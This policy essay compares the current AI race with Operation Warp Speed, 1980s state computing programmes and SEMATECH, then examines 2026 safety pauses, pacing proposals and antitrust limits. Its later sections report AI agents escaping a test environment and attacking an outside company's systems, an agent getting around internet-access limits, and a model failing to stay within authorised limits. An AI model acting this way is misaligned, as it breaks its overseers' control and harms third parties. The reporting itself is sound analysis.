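The trials could show clearly whether the vaccines worked. In Pfizer's main trial, about half of the volunteers received the vaccine and the rest received a dummy injection, and neither they nor their doctors knew which. Eight people in the vaccine group fell ill with Covid, compared with 162 in the other group, an efficacy of about 95%. Moderna's result was almost the same.

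In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, each team chooses its own level of safety, but the FDA effectively set a minimum for every vaccine company. A company could hurry through its paperwork or build a factory early, but it gained nothing by skipping the large trial because it couldn't sell an untested vaccine. Moderna's bonus for early authorisation was also less dangerous because Moderna couldn't authorise its own vaccine. The threat of lawsuits was a much weaker reason for companies to be careful, since federal law protected them from most injury claims.

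A company could also succeed without finishing first. The government wanted more doses than any one company could make, and it bought 300 million from Moderna even though Pfizer finished first. A true development race would have put much more pressure on the regulator.

The FDA still faced political pressure. President Donald Trump wanted a vaccine before the election on 3 November 2020, and the White House delayed the FDA's October guidance. The FDA was also less independent than it might appear, because it is part of the Department of Health and Human Services, which was helping to run Warp Speed. But it had published its main test in advance, which made it hard to relax the standard unnoticed. In September nine vaccine makers, including the companies behind all six candidates, had publicly promised to wait for evidence from large trials, perhaps because they worried that people would refuse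 a vaccine they thought politicians had rushed.

The standard was still lower than in normal times. A full licence usually requires at least six months of safety data, but the FDA granted the first emergency authorisations after about two. Trials with tens of thousands of volunteers also cannot reliably detect a side effect that affects one person in a million. In April 2021 American officials recommended pausing Janssen's vaccine after six reports of a rare and severe type of blood clot. They found the problem because they kept monitoring the vaccine after authorisation, and they could stop injections while they investigated.

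### An Operation Warp Speed for AI

In a 2025 Washington Examiner article, *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI*, the economist and AI entrepreneur Sebastien Laye proposed copying the vaccine programme. He thought a new Manhattan Project was not feasible because the leading researchers already worked for a few private companies. He wanted the government to set a common goal and tests of whether it had been met, coordinate computing power and infrastructure, and protect the companies from spies. The government would also fund a few ambitious projects in public laboratories and start-ups, work with allies, and manage what the public learned.

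The goal would be AIR-10, a system that automates AI research well enough to make ten years' progress in one. Laye wrote that he was certain the United States could reach it within a year with the right coordination. He gave no calculation to support this and only pointed out that Warp Speed had produced mRNA vaccines in a year.

Operation Warp Speed built on earlier work. The Defense Department's research agency had funded Moderna's mRNA technology as early as 2013, and Moderna began its first human trial of a Covid vaccine two months before the programme started. Warp Speed sped up testing and manufacturing, where more money and fewer pauses could save months. A government could similarly speed up data centre construction. But an automated researcher may depend on ideas that nobody has had yet, which a government cannot order in advance.

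Measuring success would be difficult too. Laye admits that AGI is hard to define and has no agreed benchmarks, and he chose AIR-10 partly to get round this. But to confirm a tenfold increase in speed, somebody would have to estimate how fast research would have gone without the system. Vaccine researchers can make this kind of comparison by giving one group a dummy injection, but there is no second AI industry to use as a control group. Officials could give the system to some research teams and not others, but this would show how quickly those teams finished their tasks, not how much faster the whole field progressed.

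Companies could also train their models to do well on the government's tests, whereas a vaccine maker cannot design a vaccine that prevents Covid only in trial volunteers. Keeping some of the AI tests secret would help, but the government would still have to show that a good score meant a tenfold gain in real research.

The most serious omission from Laye's plan is a regulator with the power to keep an unsafe system off the market. His tests would establish whether a company had built AIR-10. Copying Warp Speed's coordination and spending without the FDA would remove what stopped companies from gaining by taking fewer precautions. Even a strict regulator would need a standard to enforce. The FDA could compare a vaccine's known harms with the illness it prevented in a defined group of people, but a general-purpose AI system has many uses, and its buyers keep finding new ones.

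Warp Speed's method would suit narrower products better. For example, a government could promise to buy any tool for detecting stolen model weights that passed a trial against professional hackers. Several companies could then compete, and the government would pay only for the tools that worked.

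## Japan's Fifth Generation project and the American response in the 1980s

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) began the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project, a ten-year attempt to build computers that could reason. By the end of 1983 the United States and Britain had launched large programmes of their own, and supporters of both pointed to Japan to justify the cost.

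### A machine built for logic

After three years of studies, MITI and the Japanese computer manufacturers set up a joint research institute, ICOT. The ministry set the goal and supplied most of the money, and the rival companies lent the staff. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) reports that the project received ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and employed around 100 young engineers.

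The technical plan rested on logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules, rather than the step-by-step instructions most computer languages require, and the machine works out what follows from them. Given that Aiko is Ken's mother, Ken is Mari's father and a parent's parent is a grandparent, it can infer that Aiko is Mari's grandmother. Useful reasoning would take enormous numbers of such inferences, so ICOT also planned parallel computers, in which many processors work at once. ICOT was therefore betting both that logic was the right language for AI and that special parallel hardware was the right way to run it.

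ICOT made detailed plans for only one stage at a time but kept to this basic approach throughout. By 1992 it had working parallel machines with about 1,000 processors in total, a language for programming them and an operating system. ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* describes experimental programs for legal reasoning and genetic data, and reports that some tasks ran dozens to hundreds of times faster than on a single processor. In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, the German computer scientist Bibel (1992) also praised the gains from parallelism, and thought the project had shown that logic could serve as one framework for designing both machines and software.

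These were real research achievements. But a customer would have compared the machine with the computers on sale in 1992, rather than with a single one of its own processors, and the project never led to a successful commercial product.

### Fear of Japan as a way to raise money

The main American response came from DARPA, the Pentagon agency that funds risky research. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding, describes how it began. Robert Kahn, who ran the agency's computing office, believed that American computer scientists had been short of money since the mid-1970s and could do much more. He took this idea to DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, in the autumn of 1981, just as Japan was unveiling its plans.

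Cooper came to believe that the Japanese project was no major threat, partly because of its technical approach. But he saw that it gave him what Roland and Shiman call "a potent political lever" for getting new money from Congress. Others were sincerely alarmed. Michael Dertouzos, who directed MIT's computer science laboratory, wrote to the heads of American computer companies to warn them. In his first written proposal, in September 1982, Kahn gave competition with Japan as the reason for spending so much and described AI as the last part of computing in which the United States still led.

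In the atomic and missile races, American officials overestimated their rivals. Cooper, by contrast, doubted that his rival was dangerous but still cited it to win funding, so an official who talks about a race when asking for money may not believe in one.

DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) promised a new generation of "machine intelligence technology". It proposed an application for each of the armed services, including a driverless vehicle that could travel 50 kilometres across country at up to 60 kilometres an hour. The vehicle would need an expert system, a program that applies an expert's knowledge as if-then rules. This system would need about 6,500 rules and have to apply 7,000 rules a second, while existing systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second.

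Kahn had not wanted to promise specific applications or dates. He said that asking for them was like asking the explorers Lewis and Clark what they would find before they set off. Cooper, who had run a NASA centre, insisted on both because he thought Congress would not pay without them. The final plan included both men's ideas, so the vehicle's designers had to wait for components that nobody had invented yet.

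Kahn, Cooper and Lynn Conway, who had been hired to carry out the plan, all left in 1985. Budget cuts followed in 1986 and 1987. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme on the programme, none of which lasted long. DARPA spent an extra $1 billion on it between 1983 and 1993, with these results:

| Part of the programme | What came of it |
|---|---|
| Driverless vehicle for the Army | DARPA cancelled it, but a related research vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University carried on |
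| Assistant for Air Force pilots | Produced some useful components before DARPA cancelled it |
| Battle management for the Navy | Gave the Navy two working expert systems for planning and analysis |
| Speech recognition and natural language | Met or exceeded the 1983 goals |
| Computer vision and general-purpose expert systems | Fell furthest short of expectations |
| Parallel computers | Worked in practical applications, but were very hard to program |

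Roland and Shiman also repeat a claim that planning software called DART helped enough with military transport in the 1991 Gulf War to justify everything the programme had spent on AI. They give no figures to support it.

When it became clear that Strategic Computing would not produce machine intelligence, nobody formally ended it. DARPA replaced that goal with "high performance computing", and the funding continued. Congress's auditors noticed the change in 1993, but Congress never asked for a full account. The government could have ended the programme at any time, but the people best placed to see that it had missed its goal were also asking for its next budget.

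The programme offers little evidence about safety. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility feared that it would produce autonomous weapons, but the technology wasn't good enough to build them.

### MCC and Alvey

American companies responded by forming the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC). William Norris, chairman of the computer maker Control Data, persuaded competitors to pay for joint research by reminding them of Japan's project. Nineteen companies had joined when MCC opened in September 1983. IBM and AT&T stayed out, reportedly because they were nervous about antitrust law, which Congress relaxed for joint research in 1984. The National Academies' *The Government Role in Civilian Technology* (1992) puts MCC's budget at about $55 million a year, almost all of it private.

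The founders had expected members to lend MCC their researchers, who would later take the results home. Members would not part with their best people, so MCC's first head, Bob Inman, hired about 90% of his researchers from elsewhere. He later said the member companies weren't reading MCC's reports. Texas Monthly's *Is MCC Obsolete?* quotes an executive at Honeywell, a founding member, who said his company had spent more than $16 million on MCC in the early years and got nothing for it. Some of the research was good, but no member bought it. Katherine Hammer, who had written software for moving data between databases, left in 1990 to sell it herself, and her company made $3.5 million in its first full year of sales.

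MCC's members could stop paying, and several did. The consortium's annual revenue eventually fell from a peak of $70 million to about $40 million, and it turned to the government, which supplied almost 40% of its budget by the mid-1990s.

Britain's Alvey programme was to spend £350 million over five years, with £200 million from the government and the rest from industry. The committee that proposed the programme had recommended that the state pay 90% of the cost of some industrial projects. Ministers set the state's share at 50% for all industrial projects because they thought a company that paid only a tenth would not be committed enough, according to Hansard (1983), the record of Parliament. Companies also had to share results with their project partners and license them to others in the programme on reasonable terms.

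Britain's Alvey programme spread its funding across chip design, software engineering, knowledge-based systems and human-computer interaction rather than concentrating on a single machine. By July 1985, it had allocated £133 million to 192 projects, an average of about £0.7 million each (Hansard, 1985). In *Policy-making in information technology*, Keliher (1987) asks why a government that advocated withdrawing from the market had put money into one of Britain's fastest-growing industries. Fear of Japan was at least part of the reason. The government began to reduce the funding in 1988.

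In *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, Treleaven argues that the project's main effect abroad was on how governments organised research. He writes that before the project, European companies and universities had very little contact with each other, even within one country. He advised several governments on such programmes, so he had some interest in believing they worked.

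### Why ordinary computers won

Many AI researchers in the early 1980s programmed in a language called Lisp, and several companies built expensive computers designed to run it. DARPA bought these Lisp machines for its researchers just as the field was turning to workstations, which were cheaper general-purpose computers. Makers of general-purpose computers sold far more machines, so they could spend more on improving each generation.

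Improvements in ordinary computers could quickly make a special machine obsolete. To use invented numbers, suppose engineers set out to build a special machine five times as fast as the ordinary computers then on sale, and ordinary computers double in speed every 18 months. The advantage will be gone in about three and a half years. If the special machine takes three years to develop, it will have about six months on the market before ordinary computers catch up, and customers will have to rewrite their software to use it.

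Researchers in DARPA's Strategic Computing programme also chose commercial computers. When Carnegie Mellon put a later version of its driverless vehicle on the road, the vehicle used a laptop that the programme had not helped develop. Thinking Machines, a start-up that built the programme's best-known parallel computer, failed as a hardware manufacturer. Some people thought DARPA's support had protected it from the market for too long.

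Public money did have lasting benefits. DARPA's MOSIS service manufactured chip designs for university researchers who could not otherwise have afforded it, and trained a generation of designers. It never became a commercial business, so DARPA kept paying for it. In Japan, the Fifth Generation project trained hundreds and perhaps thousands of engineers in advanced computer science, according to a 1992 New York Times report reproduced by Watkins. That figure may be much higher than Ishikawa's count of about 100 because it includes people who worked on the project inside the companies.

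Of the two programmes' ideas, parallel computing has lasted best. Companies now train AI models on chips that do thousands of calculations at once. MITI and DARPA were right that AI would need parallel machines, but they expected those machines to run programs based on logic and hand-written rules, rather than today's models, which learn from data. The chips used for training also developed more from video game hardware than from either programme.

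The largest missed opportunity was probably networking. Kahn had helped to design the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and considered networks central to his plan, but a colleague kept them out of the programme. By the time the programme added them in the late 1980s, another public body, the National Science Foundation, was leading the work. In *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, Bowen contrasts the huge sums DARPA spent on AI with the World Wide Web, which Tim Berners-Lee developed with almost no financial support. This contrast is a fair criticism of DARPA's priorities but a poor argument against public funding, since European governments fund CERN, the laboratory where Berners-Lee worked, and American agencies had financed the network the web ran on.

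### SEMATECH and duplicated research

SEMATECH had a narrower aim than any of these programmes. Fourteen American chip manufacturers that were losing market share formed the consortium in 1987 to improve how they made chips, and the government contributed $100 million a year. The members continued to compete in selling chips. SEMATECH borrowed staff from its members, which MCC had failed to do.

Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, tested two explanations of what the consortium did. Membership may have committed companies to do more of the research that also helps their rivals, which they may otherwise do too little of. In that case, their research spending should have risen. Or membership may have let them share work that each would otherwise have done separately, in which case their spending should have fallen. Their earlier draft, *High Tech R&D Subsidies*, explains that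 only the first effect justifies a subsidy, because companies that save money by sharing research have a good reason to pay for it themselves.

The members' spending on research fell relative to their sales, which suggests that they were sharing research. But the effect was small and only marginally significant, and *SEMATECH Revisited*, a later assessment, finds several conceptual and statistical problems in the study. The fall alone cannot show that the companies eliminated duplicate research. They might have done less research overall, or their sales might have grown quickly enough to lower the share spent on research without any cuts.

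Congress's auditors were more positive, concluding in 1992 that SEMATECH had shown that such a consortium could help improve an industry's technological position. Reason's *No Thanks For Sharing* contrasts this conclusion with Irwin and Klenow's. Both could be right, since SEMATECH may have helped the industry even if its members would have paid for it without the government. The example suggests that AI companies could work together on a shared problem, such as protecting model weights from theft, without merging or ceasing to compete on products.

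### Did governments pick the wrong technology?

People often conclude from the 1980s that governments are bad at choosing technologies. The Fifth Generation project supports this view fairly well, because it stuck with logic programming for a decade while the computer market moved in other directions. Japan also spent two decades developing an analogue system for high-definition television. When the system was reaching the market in 1992, some engineers already expected digital television to replace it. The economists Linda Cohen and Roger Noll, whose work the Cato Institute cites, expect such mistakes because politicians are tempted to use technology programmes to reward their constituents.

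But private companies made some of the same mistakes. MCC wrote 70% of its chip-design programs in Lisp between 1985 and 1988, and none of its members ever adopted the language. Its founders had also invested heavily in large mainframe computers shortly before that business collapsed. Public and private funders listened to many of the same experts, so it isn't surprising that they made similar mistakes. Governments may be slower to give up a bad choice, as Japan's ten years of logic programming suggest, but DARPA moved its researchers to workstations quickly.

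Nobody seems to have made a fair comparison, which would start with every large computing project that began in the early 1980s, public or private, including those of companies that closed and left no records. It would count the money lost on each project and the benefits to people outside it, such as engineers who trained there and then worked elsewhere, and it would allow for different aims. Roland and Shiman suggest that perhaps 85% of DARPA's attempts fail, a rate that would ruin most companies but may be acceptable for an agency whose job is to try what companies won't.

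Some of DARPA's choices may have been right but too early. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's history, suggests that many of the agency's goals were premature, and driverless vehicles did eventually arrive. More money or a better manager might not have helped much in 1983. A government can choose well more easily when it is trying to catch up with a product that somebody already sells, as China is with advanced chips. For research at the frontier, Roland and Shiman recommend funding a broad range of capabilities and leaving others to combine them into finished systems. Kahn had wanted something similar, but Cooper did not believe Congress would fund it.

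## The race among American AI companies

OpenAI set off the present race, without any government asking it to, when it released ChatGPT, a free chatbot, on 30 November 2022. More than a million people signed up within five days. Google had invented much of the technology behind ChatGPT and had similar chatbots that it had not released. Its managers reportedly declared a "code red". Microsoft invested a reported $10 billion in OpenAI in January 2023. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February, and Microsoft presented one for its search engine the next day. An advertisement showed Bard making a mistake about a telescope, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Microsoft's chatbot insulted and threatened some early users, so the company limited the length of conversations.

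Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021 because they doubted that OpenAI would develop AI safely, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Anthropic trained the first version of its model, Claude, in spring 2022 but kept it for safety research and did not release it until early 2023, when the public already had a similar model. This caution may have delayed the race by some months, but it let OpenAI win the first large group of users.

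### Why each company hurries

A better model attracts customers, whose payments help buy the computing power for the next one. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, fourteen times as much as a year earlier. In the third quarter alone it earned about $17 billion, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge*. It spent nearly $9 billion on infrastructure and computing power in the first half and about $5 billion in the third quarter. The income isn't very secure, because many customers can easily switch to a better or cheaper model. OpenAI has already cut the prices of its cheaper models and told investors that it might cut them again, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*.

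Companies also compete for investors. Two sources told Reuters in October 2026 that OpenAI was moving quickly to secure commitments before Anthropic sold shares to the public. Unlike the government-funded Manhattan Project, an AI company has to persuade investors each time it raises money, and that is harder when a rival has a better model.

Few people know how to train a frontier model, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration* cites a report that Meta's pay package for one specialist from Apple came to more than $200 million in 2025. Ambitious researchers generally want to work on the best models, so a company that falls behind may lose them as well as its customers. Chips are also scarce, so a company that can afford to place a large order early leaves fewer for the others.

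The leaders also believe that AI will do more and more of the research on AI, so whoever has the best model can improve it fastest. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

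A model that speeds up AI research can widen the leader's advantage in capability without lengthening its lead in time. Suppose two companies are six months apart, and a model doubles the speed of research at any company that has it. The leader gets this model first and does twelve months' worth of ordinary research in the six months before its rival gets there. The gap in capability has doubled, but the rival now also works at double speed, so it still needs only six months to cover the gap. To get further ahead in time, the leader would have to turn its advantage into something lasting, such as more customers and more chips. A constant six-month delay could still matter enormously if the gap in capability grew so wide that the leader took most of the market before the rival caught up.

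Some American AI companies own shares in their rivals. Microsoft owns roughly 27% of OpenAI, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*. It also bought shares in Anthropic in November 2026, as did Google and the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team that profits from its rival's success has less reason to take risks to beat it. But these shareholders don't run the safety tests at OpenAI or Anthropic, and the people who do still gain most if their own company wins.

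### How often the lead changes

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to its *The Epoch Brief* (2026), GPT-4 held the top score for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* counts 17 changes of leader after Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in early 2024, and puts the median lead at about seven weeks.

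Those seven weeks are a model's typical lead. A company's lead can last longer, because the company may replace its own best model with a newer one. The index also leaves out models that companies keep private, and the ranking depends on which tests go into it. In September 2026, Epoch gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a record score of 167, while Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs a different index, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 first and Astra second. Still, the record shows that no company has kept a long public lead since early 2024, so each has good reason to expect that it will lose its place if it delays.

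It is harder to say whether competition makes the technology itself advance faster. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, roughly 90% faster than before. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 on the index, and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. The acceleration began at about the time GPT-4 lost its lead, which is consistent with competition speeding up progress.

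But at about the same time, in September 2024, OpenAI released o1, the first of its reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi examines data that OpenAI published in November 2026 on pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. By this measure, OpenAI's models barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training and from reasoning models. One company could have discovered these methods on its own, although competition may have helped them spread.

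The pace also stayed fairly steady after 2024, while the lead kept changing and spending rose sharply. If competition were the main cause of the speed, one might expect the pace to have increased as competition did. Perhaps competition did speed up the work, but each further point on the index became harder to gain.

Spending figures are similarly weak evidence of a race. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets, here mostly data centres and chips) of about $725 billion for 2026, 77% more than in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. That is two and a half times what Apollo cost up to its first landing, in 2025 dollars. But much of that equipment runs existing models for customers rather than training better ones, and a monopolist that expected strong demand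 would also build data centres.

In Loury's model of patent races, firms compete for a prize of fixed value, and each spends less when it has more rivals. AI companies have spent more as they gained rivals, probably because they think the prize has grown. The clearest sign of rivalry is the timing of particular decisions, such as Google announcing Bard one day before Microsoft's event. This timing shows that companies bring forward announcements and fundraising because of each other, but it is much weaker evidence of how fast research would have gone without rivals.

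### Caution that depends on a lead

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it takes as its models become more powerful, and dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

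Armstrong and colleagues predict something close to this for a race in which all competitors can see each other's capabilities. In their model, the leader takes only as much care over safety as its lead allows. A reasonable argument for the change is that a company that stops alone may hand the lead to someone less careful. But if every company followed the same policy, none would stop until one of them was well ahead, and publicly visible leads have been short.

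Anthropic did hold a model back out of caution in 2026, but at a time when its lead was large enough to absorb the delay. In October its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on X that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June. Selected partners used Mythos in the meantime to find and fix software vulnerabilities. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog essay, quotes Amodei as saying that the delay probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

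Competition can also make companies more careful. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "race to the top" and gives recruitment as his main example. He asks candidates who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Amodei has an interest in believing this and gives no figures, but companies that pay so much for researchers would probably listen to them.

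Amodei admits that a company can set an example more effectively when it leads, and that leading speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi replies that Anthropic therefore makes others race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. Amodei also says that setting an example works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. That weakens the case for trying to stay ahead, unless leading adds a lot of influence.

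### What the companies held back in 2026

Security incidents prompted several of the year's pauses. In July, AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) escaped from a test environment at OpenAI and attacked another company's systems. Other companies, including Anthropic, had similar but less severe incidents.

Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's own account, *Path to Astra* (2026), describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for models it intended to release. OpenAI delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. After an agent got around limits on its internet access in late September, OpenAI paused further training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to Press Trust of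 India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the company's pauses in August. The table's information on its November delay comes from The Straits Times and from UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

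| Company | What it held back | For how long | What it continued or did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | General release of Mythos | February to June | Let selected partners use it |
| OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks, announced in August | Began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September |
| Anthropic | Outside cyber tests and some riskier training | Several weeks in the summer | Released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September |
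| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved in September | Released version 6.2 by late November |
| Anthropic | Pre-training of its next major model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Continued smaller research runs |

The companies chose these interruptions without an order from the state. The interruptions were real but short. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and Google released Gemini Neon, which was well received, the same month, according to Zvi's *AI #196*.

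Anthropic announced its November delay after the fact, on the 30th, and said no incident had caused it. It moved dozens of engineers from improving models to safety and security work, with more than 100 other employees to follow, and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It said it would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January. It had also postponed full internal use of one frontier model and paused general release of new ones. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date, and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough.

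The company also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Safety work is exempt. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days absurdly short. He assumes for the sake of argument that there will be six more generations of Claude between the start of full recursive self-improvement and a critical level of capability. On that assumption, Anthropic's wait would add 84 days, and the legal minimum Amodei proposes would add about 12 to 18 months. Both estimates are upper limits, because a company can continue research with its previous model while it waits. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

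### Asking to slow down together

A company that slows down alone may lose customers, researchers and investors to those that don't. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, therefore argued for slowing down together. The essay links to *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter by employees of AI companies. Amodei wrote that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones, but that the extra time would be useful now because researchers can learn this from today's models.

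Amodei proposed that frontier companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, much as some banks have government supervisors working inside them. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic adopted the first step on its own. The plan depends on outside evaluators because no company will keep to a slower pace for long if it suspects others are cheating. A possible weakness is that the evaluators may not be independent. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic will pay one of its evaluators, the consultancy Accenture, $1 billion over five years.

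Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Amodei the same day and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI business, wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither reply endorsed the whole plan, and that Musk's contained no policy. Altman's quick promise supports Amodei's idea of a race to the top, although admitting evaluators is a much smaller concession than delaying a model.

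Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not endorse the call. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, he argued that companies already have a strong reason to correct their models' behaviour, because customers will never buy a dangerous product. But customers have less reason to avoid a product that harms somebody else than one that harms them. The agents that escaped in July attacked an outside company, and OpenAI has continued to grow.

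Others doubted Amodei's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a race for market share and investors' money is dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning it when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed a slowdown. If every company slows down equally, the leader stays in front. The American Conservative adds that rich companies can bear the cost of new rules more easily than small ones. Amodei could sincerely fear the technology and still benefit from his proposal, so the better test of the proposal is whether its rules would restrict Anthropic as much as its rivals.

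Any joint limit needs something outsiders can measure. OpenAI has suggested perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. It published its own figures as a first step towards the common standards that companies promised to develop in a voluntary White House accord. Altman hopes developers can agree on common limits. But perplexity covers only pre-training, and scores from different companies are hard to compare because they split text into pieces differently. OpenAI also acknowledged that publishing its figures lets competitors see more clearly where it stands. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, such openness can make a close and decisive race more dangerous, so publishing the figures without agreeing on a limit might do harm.

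### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that whether an agreement is legal depends largely on how a court classifies it. Courts treat a bare agreement to restrict output as illegal, whatever the reason for it. They judge restrictions that form part of a legitimate joint project by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

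If five AI companies agreed not to train models above a certain size, a court could treat the agreement much like one among five cement makers to produce less cement. If they instead did safety research together and each set its own timetable, the court would be more likely to apply the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. John Bergmayer, a lawyer at the campaign group Public Knowledge, thinks the companies created their own problem by talking about a slowdown, when they could have proposed common safety procedures that delayed releases as a side effect.

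Antitrust lawyers disagree about how serious the obstacle is. David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that an agreement that prevents a catastrophe increases output and is legal as part of a wider collaboration. But cooperation for a good cause can also lead to illegal agreements. The European Commission fined carmakers the equivalent of about $1 billion because they had worked together on technology to reduce emissions and then agreed not to do better than the law required. AI companies that set a common safety standard could agree never to exceed it. Another danger, according to AI Central, is that a company that helps set the standard also influences when a competitor may release its model.

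In September 2026 a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to slow down, possibly at the expense of paying subscribers (AP, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Public praise for an essay is weak evidence of an agreement. But defending against a lawsuit can take years and a lot of money, which may discourage companies from joining even a legal agreement.

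Some possible solutions need no new law. A company can describe a planned collaboration to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object. Stanley Woodward, who heads the antitrust division, has said that any frontier company with a concern would get a meeting, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. The government could also issue new guidance. In December 2024 it withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and it had not replaced them by July 2026. A 2014 statement that allows companies to share technical information about cyberattacks could serve as a template. It would help AI companies warn each other about faults, but it offers little guidance on agreements about when to train or release a model.

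Congress could go further and create an antitrust exemption. The protection it gave joint research in 1984, and later extended, only partly covers a joint slowdown. Amodei asked for "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, replied that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the combination would keep out new competitors. His predecessor Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, former head of the antitrust division, also think existing law leaves enough room for genuine safety work. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The question was still open on 17 November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether such an agreement needs special protection.

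A law that imposed the same limit on every company would avoid most of this problem, because the companies would not have to agree with each other. Amodei prefers a law because it would also bind companies that refuse to cooperate. It would work rather like the FDA's minimum standard for Covid vaccines. His proposals in November included compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and a legal limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement.

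### What a stock market listing changes

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The listing raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, and a private sale to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia raised another $26 billion. SpaceX had raised about $75 billion when it listed in June, and OpenAI may list in 2027.

With that much money, Anthropic can more easily afford a delay. A listing also requires a company to tell investors about its risks, and false statements can bring legal trouble. Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October, disclosed that the company had put off pre-training a new model "for more than a month" to protect its weights from theft. It also warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue. Because of the legal risk, the prospectus is better evidence of the delay than the essay that followed, though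 outsiders still cannot check the dates.

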